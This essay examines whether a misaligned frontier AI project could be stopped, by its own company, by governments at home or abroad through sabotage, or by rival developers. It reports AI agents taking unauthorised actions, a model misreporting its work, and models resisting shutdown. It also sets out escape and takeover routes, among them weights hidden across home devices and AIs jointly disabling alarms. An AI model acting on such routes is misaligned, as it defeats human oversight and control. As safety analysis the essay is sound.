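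The committee has the same evidence in both endings. The researchers get conclusive proof only after the slowdown, by isolating copies of Agent-4 and questioning them at length. They couldn't have done this while the whole project ran on Agent-4. A developer that insists on proof before slowing down might therefore never get it.

The second ending, the slowdown, is optimistic about the humans' chances. Agent-4 handles the company's cybersecurity, yet it doesn't resist when staff lock its shared memory. AI 2027 also calls it very plausible that nobody would have caught Agent-4's scheming, and says that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation.

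### What companies did in 2026

Real companies have faced easier decisions so far. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In this kind of training, a model learns from scores for its attempts. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while it did smaller ones. OpenAI cited both the break-in and early signs that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached a critical level of skill at cyberattacks.

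Competition didn't prevent OpenAI from pausing. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced the pause days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough for it to keep going. Anthropic wasn't slowing development broadly, though it did plan to withhold an internal model that appeared stronger than its best existing one, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

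About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some training environments to install real-time monitoring and strengthen their isolation. It had moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). All of these pauses followed incidents. Fortune (2026) quotes Roon, a popular AI commentator, who hoped that companies would act "proactively" next time.

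On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to launch in October. According to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), the model was better than its predecessors at completing hard tasks without help, but it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to proceed without asking users for permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

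Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". She explained that it had become more persistent, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The fault was therefore closely related to the quality that made the model useful, which is a reason to expect such conflicts again.

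The decision shows that bad results in alignment tests can stop a launch that is only days or weeks away. But a company can cancel a release and keep using the model internally, where a failed project would be most dangerous. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that OpenAI wants development to be safe inside the company too. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had introduced an alignment evaluation that could block internal use. It responded to GPT-6.1's failure, however, by concentrating on making future models safe, and it expected those models to be even more capable.

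The best example of a delay without an emergency is Anthropic's decision in November to move the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training, from that month to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to secure its model weights and improve alignment, that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work and had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

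How much Anthropic gave up is disputable. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, six weeks would be nearly half of it. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a response from the AI Futures Project (Lifland, 2026), estimates that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic continued its other research, so when pretraining starts in January, it can use whatever the company has learned by then.

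One commenter on StanislavKrym's post questioned whether Anthropic's pause was real, since the company might have just finished pretraining other models and planned to spend the time on post-training anyway. Another replied that after such a public statement, an employee would probably expose a sham.

Anthropic is also trying out a rule that seems more modest but may matter more. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model in research meant to make later models more capable. Lifland estimates that following this rule throughout a takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require longer waits. The rule would be hardest to keep during an intelligence explosion, because if progress were ten times as fast as it is today,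 a 14-day wait would be equivalent to a wait of more than four months now.

Developers can therefore delay a training run or a release by weeks, and Anthropic did so without an incident forcing it to. Mowshowitz thinks the company's wider record is mixed, since it gave up money or time for safety in some decisions but not in others. None of these decisions required a company to give up its leading system for an unknown period during an intelligence explosion, while a rival was level with it. Anthropic's delay was planned to end in January, whereas a company that halted a failed project might not know when it could restart.

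### What the company must still control

A company that decides to stop its project needs control of its computers. OpenAI described its safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that, within 35 seconds of an instruction, the company can stop models in its research systems from producing output. It also reports that the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet.

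With a switch that fast, nearly all the delay comes from people deciding whether to use it. People also have to keep control of the switch. OpenAI's agents took over parts of its computing cluster in July. A more capable system with that much control might disable the switch, and in experiments some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down.

Restarting takes much longer than stopping. After the break-in, OpenAI immediately paused many of the jobs its frontier models were running and had to decide case by case which could safely resume. In mid-August, engineers still had to move a significant number of Astra jobs to more secure systems. Managers who expect a restart to take weeks will be slower to order a halt.

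The company also has to account for every copy of the weights. Developers save many versions of a model during training, and OpenAI's July halt missed one that ran for four more days. A halt also may not end with deletion. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of every model it releases, and of every model in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists, so after a halt it would have to guard the copies for years. OpenAI encrypts saved versions of Astra and similar models, which helps only if the model cannot obtain the keys. Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters to protect its models from theft.

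The third requirement is a staff that understands the work well enough to carry on without the AI. As research is automated, staff gradually lose that understanding. In June, Amodei noted in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI now wrote most of the leading companies' code, though it could hardly program at all four years earlier.

Suppose a company's engineers can properly check 1,000 software changes a week. If AI raises the number of changes from 1,000 a week to 10,000, they can check only one in ten, and before long nobody on the staff has read most of the software the company runs. New recruits never learn to do the work without AI. The company can still switch the AI off, but its engineers will then struggle to tell which unread changes are faulty, or to repair the tools they need to check them.

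Oversight comes to depend on AI in the same way. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, and hopes this will let its safeguards keep pace with what models can do. Monitoring already adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power the monitored work requires, and no human team could read all the output being monitored.

EleutherAI, a research group, describes the danger as a race in which more capable AI is better both at evading monitors and at building them. As long as people catch and correct uncooperative behaviour, the AI helps them build monitors good enough to catch the next fault. If they miss too much, they can no longer trust its help. The next monitors are then worse, so people miss even more and lack the tools to catch up.

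*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which a developer, OpenBrain, has only about ten experienced alignment researchers inside the project and relies on older models to watch the newer ones. In the ending where OpenBrain keeps Agent-4, people can still read all of the code, but they can't understand it. Even in the ending where OpenBrain slows down, the staff use Agent-4's help to train Safer-1, because people working alone have little chance of keeping up. They mistrust Agent-4 but accept its help because they think they can keep it under control.

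The developer could fall back on an older model instead, but that model may have the same fault if the developer trained it by the same method. In the AI 2027 scenario, all of Agent-4's predecessors are misaligned too, though less able to act on it. The older model may also fail to understand its successor's work.

A company can find out how much it depends on its AI by practising working without it. Lifland values the 14-day wait partly as practice, and during each wait Anthropic's researchers will have to work on new capabilities without their newest model. They will still have the previous one, so the wait won't test whether they could manage with no AI at all. That test would be easiest to run now, because it will become more disruptive with each further step in automation. In a fast takeoff, a board that delays a halt for a month to gather better evidence may find that the halt has become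 more disruptive and less likely to work.

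## Whether a government could stop it from outside

A government can order a halt that a company's board would not choose. The order can bind every developer in the country at once, so the board would not have to worry about losing ground to domestic rivals. But the order has no legal force abroad, and it may not stop the system anywhere once the system has copied itself to machines that nobody has identified.

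### An order at home

The European Union has the most explicit powers over AI developers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that provide general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and then ask the company to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

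Legislators designed these powers for products on the market. Withdrawing a product takes it away from customers, but the most dangerous system in a failed project may have no customers. The Act largely exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on sale, and a company could argue that this covers a system it uses only in-house. The leading American developers also keep most of their machines in the United States, where the Commission can't send anyone to switch them off, though it can fine the companies.

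A US president could send someone to stop the project, but would probably have to rely on older emergency laws meant for other purposes. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block transactions, but only to deal with a threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. The Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress has to renew periodically, lets the president direct companies' materials, services and facilities towards national defence. A president might use it to claim the computing power that a project runs on, although Congress meant it to increase companies' output, not halt it. The Communications Act of 1934 comes closest to authorising a shutdown. After proclaiming a war or the threat of one, the president can close facilities for communication by wire, but it is unclear whether a data centre counts as such a facility.

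On 8 April 1952, President Harry Truman seized the steel industry on doubtful legal authority to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The next day a judge refused to block the seizure, but another ruled it unlawful on 29 April, and the Supreme Court agreed on 2 June. The government held the mills for most of those 55 days. In a ten-week takeoff, 55 days of control over a developer's data centres could be enough to stop the project. But a judge could also block a halt on its first day, with little time to learn what was at stake.

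Officials would depend on other people to carry out a shutdown order. A cooperative company could do it almost at once, as OpenAI's 35-second switch suggests. If the company refused, or no longer controlled its own systems, officials could turn to the owner of the buildings, which is often a cloud company that rents machines to the developer. Failing that, they could cut the electricity. Data centres have batteries and diesel generators for power cuts, so someone would have to go to the site and turn those off too. Shutting down one site may not be enough, because models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres, as Vox points out. Teams would have to shut down every site at the same time, or the system could keep running wherever it still had power.

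Most of the delay would come before anyone reached a data centre. The times in this table are guesses for illustration.

| Step | Government with a rehearsed plan | Government without one |
|---|---|---|
| A warning from inside the company reaches the right officials | 1 day | 2 weeks |
| Experts confirm that the fault is real | 3 days | 4 weeks |
| Leaders decide, and lawyers find a legal basis | 1 day | 3 weeks |
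| Staff shut down the system at every site | 1 day | 1 week |
| Total | 6 days | 10 weeks |
| Progress in that time at ten times today's pace | 2 months' worth | nearly 2 years' worth |

Governments were closer to the right-hand column in July 2025, when RAND, an American research organisation, looked at their preparations. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response, and no agreement on which warning signs matter most. Without a threshold, officials would have to decide during an incident whether it was an emergency.

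Governments can act much faster when the danger is obvious. On 11 September 2001, American aviation officials ordered every civilian aircraft in the country's airspace to land, about an hour after the first hijacked airliner hit the World Trade Center. They had never given such an order before, yet the airspace was clear of civilian aircraft about two and a half hours later. Officials already knew something was wrong, and pilots land aircraft every day. Companies would be as ready to halt an AI project only if they practised doing so, and the danger might never be as obvious.

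Gruetzemacher wants governments and companies to install circuit breakers that act automatically, as stock exchanges do when they suspend trading because prices are falling too quickly. If a breaker failed, the machines would end up disconnected. He thinks this would be politically easy to do now, but he recommends it mainly for accidents, such as many AI agents reacting to one another faster than people can follow. Against a system that actively resists control, he recommends deliberate escalation, in which higher authorities approve each harsher step and nobody relaxes a measure until they have confirmed that doing so is safe. A misaligned system of the kind discussed here would fall under this slower procedure. Gruetzemacher does allow for automatic shutdowns triggered at extreme thresholds, in case an AI has damaged people's ability to respond.

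### Sabotage of a foreign project

A government that wants to stop a project in another country has to use persuasion, threats or sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that powerful states would turn to sabotage. A state that alone had superintelligence could develop weapons faster than its rivals could counter them, and might even make their nuclear arsenals useless. Since the rivals could not trust it to hold back, they would disable the project before it succeeded. They might start with covert sabotage, go on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, strike the data centres with missiles. If every government expects this response, none should try to gain sole control of superintelligence. The paper calls this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

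The argument also covers failed projects. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) propose making fully automated AI research one of the triggers for sabotage. They note that a developer could easily lose control of its system during such research, so even allies of the developer's country would have reason to fear the research.

The advantage of foreign sabotage over every other way of stopping a failed project is that nobody has to discover that the system is misaligned. A rival that attacks because research has become automated will do so whether or not the system is aligned, so sabotage could stop a misaligned system that the developer's own monitoring had missed. It would also wreck sound projects.

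However, deterrence works on leaders who have not started yet. If a failed project is already running at full speed, deterrence has failed and the sabotage itself has to work. The rival has to see what is happening, do enough damage in time, and avoid starting a war.

Spies can find frontier data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that these cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that a developer couldn't easily put them underground. It is harder to tell what the computers inside are doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing to superintelligence, when it is preparing a nationwide cloud service. It is just as possible to miss real progress, because satellite photographs don't show better algorithms. In January 2025, the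 Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a strong model that had needed much less computing power than its American equivalents.

Even a well-informed rival would have to decide when automation had gone too far. AI's share of Anthropic's research grew over several months in 2026, with no obvious moment for a rival to attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem" in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Unlike a nuclear launch, which plainly crosses a line, a state's progress toward superintelligence can come in steps that are each too small to justify a war.

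Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need exact limits. The United States has never said precisely which cyberattack on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. Governments can also clarify their limits over time, through talks and early, minor acts of sabotage. This is a good answer for a government that wants to stay well within the limits, but it doesn't help the other side judge whether someone has crossed them.

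Inspections would help with that, and MAIM's supporters expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept them. In *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis objects that this is circular. A state can't credibly threaten to attack a rival for crossing a line if it needs inspections to detect the crossing. To get inspections, it would have to threaten something else the rival values, which comes close to blackmail. Abecassis would prefer limits on chip-making and on large concentrations of computing power, which other countries can monitor, but states would have to agree on those limits before an intelligence explosion began.

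### What sabotage could achieve, and how soon

Critics doubt that an attack would stop a project for long. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and go back to an earlier saved version. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached. If a similar attack destroyed 11 per cent of an AI company's chips, and its work slowed in proportion, a year's research would take about thirteen and a half months. In war games he has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects. Both sides slowed down, but neither stopped, even when players used missiles, though he admits that the sample is small.

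Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be worthwhile even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. A developer that fears sabotage has to spend money on protection and may avoid the riskiest methods. They also say that powerful states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. Neither the threat of sabotage nor a block on chips would make much difference in a fast takeoff, because the developer would already have chosen its methods and would have the chips it needed for the next ten weeks.

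Physical damage would slow the project more. If a missile strike destroyed nine tenths of a developer's computing power, research at ten times today's pace would fall back to about today's pace, assuming progress is proportional to computing power. The developer could not rebuild within weeks, however clever its AI was, because construction takes months. A two-month halt to research at the tenfold pace would lose as much progress as twenty months of research at today's pace. People could use the delay to find the fault, provided the developer didn't move the work elsewhere.

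A rapidly improving AI would probably make its developer's networks much harder to break into, so the quieter forms of sabotage might stop working just when they were most needed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that rivals could then threaten only missile attacks, and that this would be dangerously unstable.

Stealing a failed project's weights would make the failure worse. A commenter who defended the MAIM paper under Wildeford and Delaney's article suggested that stealing a rival's weights is also a kind of maiming, because it narrows the gap between the two states. But if the system is misaligned, the thief now has a misaligned system too, and the first state's developer can no longer stop it by shutting down its own machines.

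The rival's time to respond depends on when it notices full automation. Abecassis worries that an intelligence explosion could move too quickly for a response. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have it lasting months to years, which would be "plenty of time to disrupt". The growth model with the 17-month estimate supports them if a foreign intelligence service recognises full automation on the day it begins, because the service then has 17 months before progress is ten times as fast as today. If the service needs 14 months to be sure, progress will already be about four times as fast as today, and three months will remain.

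Escalating gradually also takes time. Suppose a government starts with covert sabotage, then issues a public warning, then launches an open cyberattack, and waits three weeks after each to see whether its rival gives way. It will be ready to use missiles after nine weeks, which is a small part of a two-year takeoff but almost all of a ten-week one. A government that expects a fast takeoff therefore has a reason to skip the gentler steps, which are meant to prevent a war.

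That war is the critics' main fear. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of attacking, and American leaders might dismiss China's threats as a bluff. AI Frontiers describes a worse possibility, in which each side attacks because it expects the other to attack first. Uncertainty about a rival's progress makes this more likely, and a fast takeoff leaves less time to resolve the uncertainty.

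Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. Frightened states would still consider sabotage, but they would have no agreed limits or channels for talking. This is a reasonable defence of having such limits, but it doesn't settle whether a foreign government would dare to attack a failed project. Fear of war could make it wait until an attack would come too late.

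Deterrence could also change where the machines are. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative American strategy of protecting AI projects against attack, hiding how advanced they are and threatening massive retaliation. A government that did this would also protect any failed project among them. If it spread the work across more sites, its own officials would have more places to shut down in an emergency.

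### Three suspects and one week

In 2025, RAND ran an exercise on what the US government might do if AI agents were already loose. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the same scenario, "Robot Insurgency", over two months starting that spring. Each run lasted two hours and needed no preparation. Participants played the president's most senior national security officials and advised the president on what to do, with a facilitator as National Security Advisor. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, 11 of them in the last run. Most of the others were analysts.

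The scenario was set 12 to 18 months in the future, with technology and politics much as they were at the time. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack takes over self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and reports of similar attacks arrive from around the world. The players don't know who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, they learn that AI agents carried out the attack without human direction. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories, and nobody knows what they want.

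The players' advice depended almost entirely on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to deter or forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, especially around Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks before the agents spread further. A government would struggle to mobilise against China while asking for its urgent help.

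Players looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they judged that the government was poor at shutting down selected systems. They didn't know which infrastructure was most vulnerable or how to disconnect it safely, and they would have needed help from the companies that made and ran it, some of them foreign. In one run, players pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and computer networks they would use to organise any of this.

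The designers chose to put a week between the two turns, and then told the players the answer. The break-in at Hugging Face suggests that a week is realistic but depends on luck. Hugging Face and OpenAI took about a week to connect their investigations, which they did through stolen passwords, and the agents had hardly tried to hide from people. A system trying to delay the response could plant evidence pointing to China, and the longer officials believed it, the closer they would come to a mistaken confrontation with China.

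The exercise is better evidence about how officials would think than about what would work, because the players didn't test their plans against an opponent. Smith and colleagues report that many players concluded "it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively" if a rogue AI was to blame. The designers had written the scenario so that the agents were everywhere by the second turn, when players in every run wanted to counterattack. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

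### Electromagnetic pulses

Vermeer (2025), who helped design the exercise, later studied some of the drastic options in a RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. He looked for methods that the United States might use alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. He assumed an extreme opponent that threatened humanity, had spread or soon would spread across the world, and could keep itself running without human maintenance.

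The most violent method is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground. Each explosion sends out an electromagnetic pulse that induces high voltages in electronics below. At its peak, the field reaches about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna and destroy small components connected to it. But buildings weaken the pulse. Metal walls without windows reduce the field about tenfold, and data centres, the most likely targets, may be among the better-shielded buildings. Vermeer thinks nobody can know how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off.

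One explosion can affect more than a million square kilometres, but the field is close to full strength over only about 100,000 of them, an area roughly the size of Iceland. Covering the mainland United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The attackers would also have to space them out, because the atmosphere needs time to recover between pulses.

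The pulses would wreck power grids and telephones that people needed to fight the AI. An AI with backups or shielded robots might recover sooner than its opponents. Unless the United States had convinced other nuclear powers of its intentions beforehand, the launches would look to them like the start of a nuclear war. Vermeer adds that if officials knew which data centres the AI was using, they would do better to cut the power there.

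### Shutting down the internet

Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, but its designers built it to survive the loss of any part. Vermeer considers three ways to try.

Large networks announce to one another which addresses they can reach. If the few biggest ones all withdrew these announcements at once, almost the whole internet would become unreachable. Most of those networks are probably outside the United States, so the US government would need to control many foreign companies at the same time. A capable AI might also set up its own routes through smaller networks.

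The domain name system is an easier target. It translates names that people can remember into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of them are headquartered in the United States. If all the servers shut down, most lookups would probably fail after about a day, when stored copies of the directory expired. But an AI has little need for memorable names and could keep its own list of addresses.

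The last approach is to disconnect the cables. The world has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks pass traffic to each other, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But satellites, links within countries and the private cables of large technology companies would still work.

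Gruetzemacher observes that partial disruption could still be useful. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte. The model can copy itself over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours. If damage to the network leaves only ten megabits per second, copying takes nine days. That would greatly slow the spread of a large model, but not the spread of small programs it had written to act for it.

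None of these measures would remove existing copies of the AI. People would have to find and delete those separately, and coordinate the work without the internet. Hospitals, banks and power companies would also lose internet access.

### Using AI against AI

Vermeer finds specialised AI tools more promising, though nobody has built one for this purpose. One type, which he calls digital vermin, would spread from computer to computer and use up processing power, leaving the rogue AI less to run on. The vermin would have to keep rewriting themselves to survive. Their makers would want a way to switch them off afterwards, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first.

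The other type is a hunter/killer AI that would search for copies of the rogue system and delete them. To win, it might need as much freedom to act as the rogue system, and then people could lose control of it too. Its advantage is that its makers could run it on whole data centres, while the rogue system might have to gather computing power from machines it had broken into.

This advantage shrinks in a fast takeoff. The developer could hardly build the hunter from the system that had escaped, so it would have to use an older model or ask a rival for one. If AI were progressing ten times as fast as it does today, a model three months older would be behind by about two and a half years of progress at today's rate. Gruetzemacher also thinks such tools would be more useful for the clean-up than during the emergency, because they can't cut a rogue system off from power and machines as quickly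 as people can.

Vermeer suggests combining the methods, starting with specialised AI, then restricting the internet, and using the electromagnetic pulse last. The specialised AI comes first because it couldn't pursue the rogue system through a network that had been switched off. He doubts that even the combination would be enough, and concludes that governments should put most of their effort into prevention and advance planning with other countries. His paper deliberately leaves out local measures such as isolating a network or cutting power to a data centre. His doubts therefore apply to a system that could be anywhere, and not necessarily to one whose location officials know.

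### Known data centres and unknown copies

Gruetzemacher separates losses of control that people could reverse through extreme sacrifice from those they could not reverse at all. The boundary depends partly on what people are willing to switch off. He sorts the responses to a hostile system into three classes.

| Class | How far the shutdown reaches | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single data centre | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, using other AI against it |
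| 1 | Parts of the computing and communications infrastructure | Closing groups of data centres, cutting networks, disabling robots |
| 2 | Electricity and industrial production over wide areas | Shutting down power grids and factories |

He expects a sudden jump after class 0 in how much officials would have to shut down, because a system that has spread beyond one data centre is unlikely to be in only two or three. Class 2 measures would probably affect billions of people by disrupting food, water and medical care. He would require very strong confirmation of the threat before anyone used them, and doubts that people could get it quickly.

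The difference in cost also changes how much evidence officials need. Suppose that stopping one company's data centres costs $5 billion, that disabling much of the internet costs $1 trillion, and that either could prevent a loss of $10 trillion. If both were certain to work, stopping the data centres would be worthwhile once the chance of a real threat exceeded 0.05 per cent, and disabling the internet once it exceeded 10 per cent. If the internet shutdown had only a one in five chance of working, its threshold would rise to 50 per cent. Officials could therefore act on a weak suspicion while the system was confined to the data centres, but would need much stronger evidence after it had spread.

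There may be a short interval between the two situations. Gruetzemacher describes a system that has just escaped its developer's control but still depends on a few identifiable machines, because it hasn't yet built up reserves elsewhere. A government could stop it then with moderate measures. A rehearsed six-day response might fit that interval, but a ten-week one almost certainly would not.

After containing a system that had spread, governments would also have to prevent its return. The system might hide pieces of its weights on thousands of home computers and phones, along with a small program that monitors the news. When governments were reported to be restoring the networks, the program could reassemble the system, with information about how people had responded the first time. People could almost certainly prevent this by replacing the affected networks and computers or leaving them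 off indefinitely. Gruetzemacher doubts that they would do either unless the disaster had already been close to existential.

By preparing, governments could make some otherwise irreversible disasters recoverable, though still very damaging. Gruetzemacher suggests giving power stations physical shutdown controls that no software can override, and stockpiling enough food and medicine for people to survive a long shutdown. Leaders who know the population can survive a shutdown will be more willing to order one. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise want the United States to put resilience ahead of either winning the race to advanced AI or slowing it down.

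While the system runs only in known data centres, the project's home government can stop it by ordinary means, and will mainly have difficulty learning of the fault and deciding to act. A foreign government can at least delay the system, but risks war by doing so. Once copies are running on unknown machines, both governments would depend on measures that might harm people more than the AI.

Officials may not know which of these situations they are in. In the earlier example of M3, a government that had shut down all the company's data centres within a minute of the first warning would still have been a week too late, because the copy abroad was already running.

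## Whether rival developers could stop or contain it

Unlike most governments, rival developers have an AI that may be nearly as capable as the one that has failed. They could use it to look for copies of the failed system, close the security holes that system relies on and help officials understand what it is doing. But a rival can also make a halt useless by continuing with a similar system of its own. How much a rival could help, and how soon it might repeat the failure, depend on how far behind it is.

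### What a four-month lag is worth

In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported that since January the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones. (Anyone can download an open-weight model, while a closed model's developer keeps the weights private.) On Epoch's capabilities index, the gap averaged 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

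The lag may be longer in cybersecurity, which matters more for containing an escaped system. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months in August. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for October. These figures compare released models, so they leave out models the leading companies use only internally. Still, four months is a realistic lag for a worked example.

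Suppose a company called Alpha is four months ahead of its rival, Beta, and both progress at today's pace. Alpha then automates its research and speeds up tenfold. Beta follows the same path four months later, without learning any of Alpha's ideas. In the first month after the speed-up, Alpha makes ten months' worth of progress and Beta makes one, so Alpha's lead grows from 4 months' worth to 13. The lead reaches 40 months' worth after four months, when Beta speeds up too and the lead stops growing.

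Beta is still four months behind by the calendar, but 40 months of progress at today's pace is a little more than the time between the releases of GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026). In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, although the second car stays three seconds behind.

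The result is very different if the speedup comes from ideas that both companies can use. If published research makes Alpha and Beta ten times as fast on the same day, Alpha is still ahead by four months of progress at the old speed, but Beta can now make that progress in 12 days.

| How the companies speed up | Beta's lag by the calendar | Alpha's lead, in progress at today's pace |
|---|---|---|
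| Both stay at today's pace | 4 months | 4 months' worth |
| Beta becomes ten times as fast four months after Alpha does | 4 months | 40 months' worth |
| Both become ten times as fast on the same day | 12 days | 4 months' worth |

Real companies would fall somewhere between the last two cases, because they keep some ideas secret and share or leak others. Suppose Alpha's system turns out to be misaligned. If ideas spread freely, Beta has an AI almost as good as Alpha's, but may be only 12 days from building the same system. If Alpha keeps its ideas secret, Beta has four months to learn from the failure, but its own AI may be too weak to compete with Alpha's.

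### From a lead to a decisive advantage

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a developer with a large lead in AI could gain the ability to overpower everyone else, even in what he called a soft takeoff, in which AI transforms the world as the Industrial Revolution did but 10 to 100 times as fast. He reasoned that a country 30 years ahead of the rest of the world during that revolution could probably have conquered it, since military technology was changing quickly. The best warships of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. At 10 to 100 times that speed, a lead of between four months and three years would be enough, and technology companies often have leads of that length.

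Kokotajlo imagined Germany's army of 1939 fighting the whole world of 1910. One critic objected that this army depended on trading partners and supplies that didn't exist in 1910.

Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake himself and wrote, "My original argument was wrong." He had assumed that a company could keep a three-year lead while everyone sped up. But if most progress comes from shared ideas, the lead shrinks in calendar time, as it did for Alpha in the 12-day case. Keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would then be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

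Kokotajlo still thought that if a single company did 30 per cent of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, it would probably gain a decisive advantage. Spying and leaks might also not speed up as much as research, which would make secrets easier to keep. Christiano had accepted that a major nation could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo answered that the company wouldn't have to fight. It could gain control of its government through lobbying, activism and some trickery, and he usually imagined that its own AIs had already taken over the company.

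*Against racing to AGI* gives reasons to doubt that even an intelligence explosion would let one developer overpower its rivals. An AI might be able to overpower a much less capable rival but not one that is only slightly behind. Military strength may also depend on having many drones and other weapons, which take time to manufacture. Rivals can catch up by training their models on the answers of the leader's model, or by stealing its weights. AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, and only level 5 would keep out the most determined states.

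The paper's main reason is that a developer must stay in control of the AI to use such an advantage. An intelligence explosion makes this harder, because each system builds the next one quickly and with less care. This is a good argument against racing, since the winner may gain nothing. It is much less reassuring about a failed project, because the AI may gain the advantage that its developer loses.

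A rival that catches up by stealing the leader's model weights or training on that model's answers is less useful as a safeguard, because its own system may have the same fault.

### Four ways for AIs to overpower people

Several AIs together might be able to take over even if none of them could alone. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage that AIs could have over people.

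| Kind of advantage | Which AIs could take over | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI, without help from any other | Alpha's system, 40 months of progress ahead, breaks into every rival's network and defeats whatever the rivals use against it. |
| Coordinated | Several AIs that are able to agree on a joint attempt | Three companies' AIs guard one another's networks. One night, by agreement, all three switch off the alarms. |
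| Short-term correlated | Several AIs that seek power at about the same time, without any agreement | A war disrupts power and communications, and several AIs each take the chance to escape. |
| Long-term correlated | Several AIs that seek power over a longer period, without any agreement | An AI copies itself to servers in one country. Six months later, an AI that has never heard of it does the same in another. |

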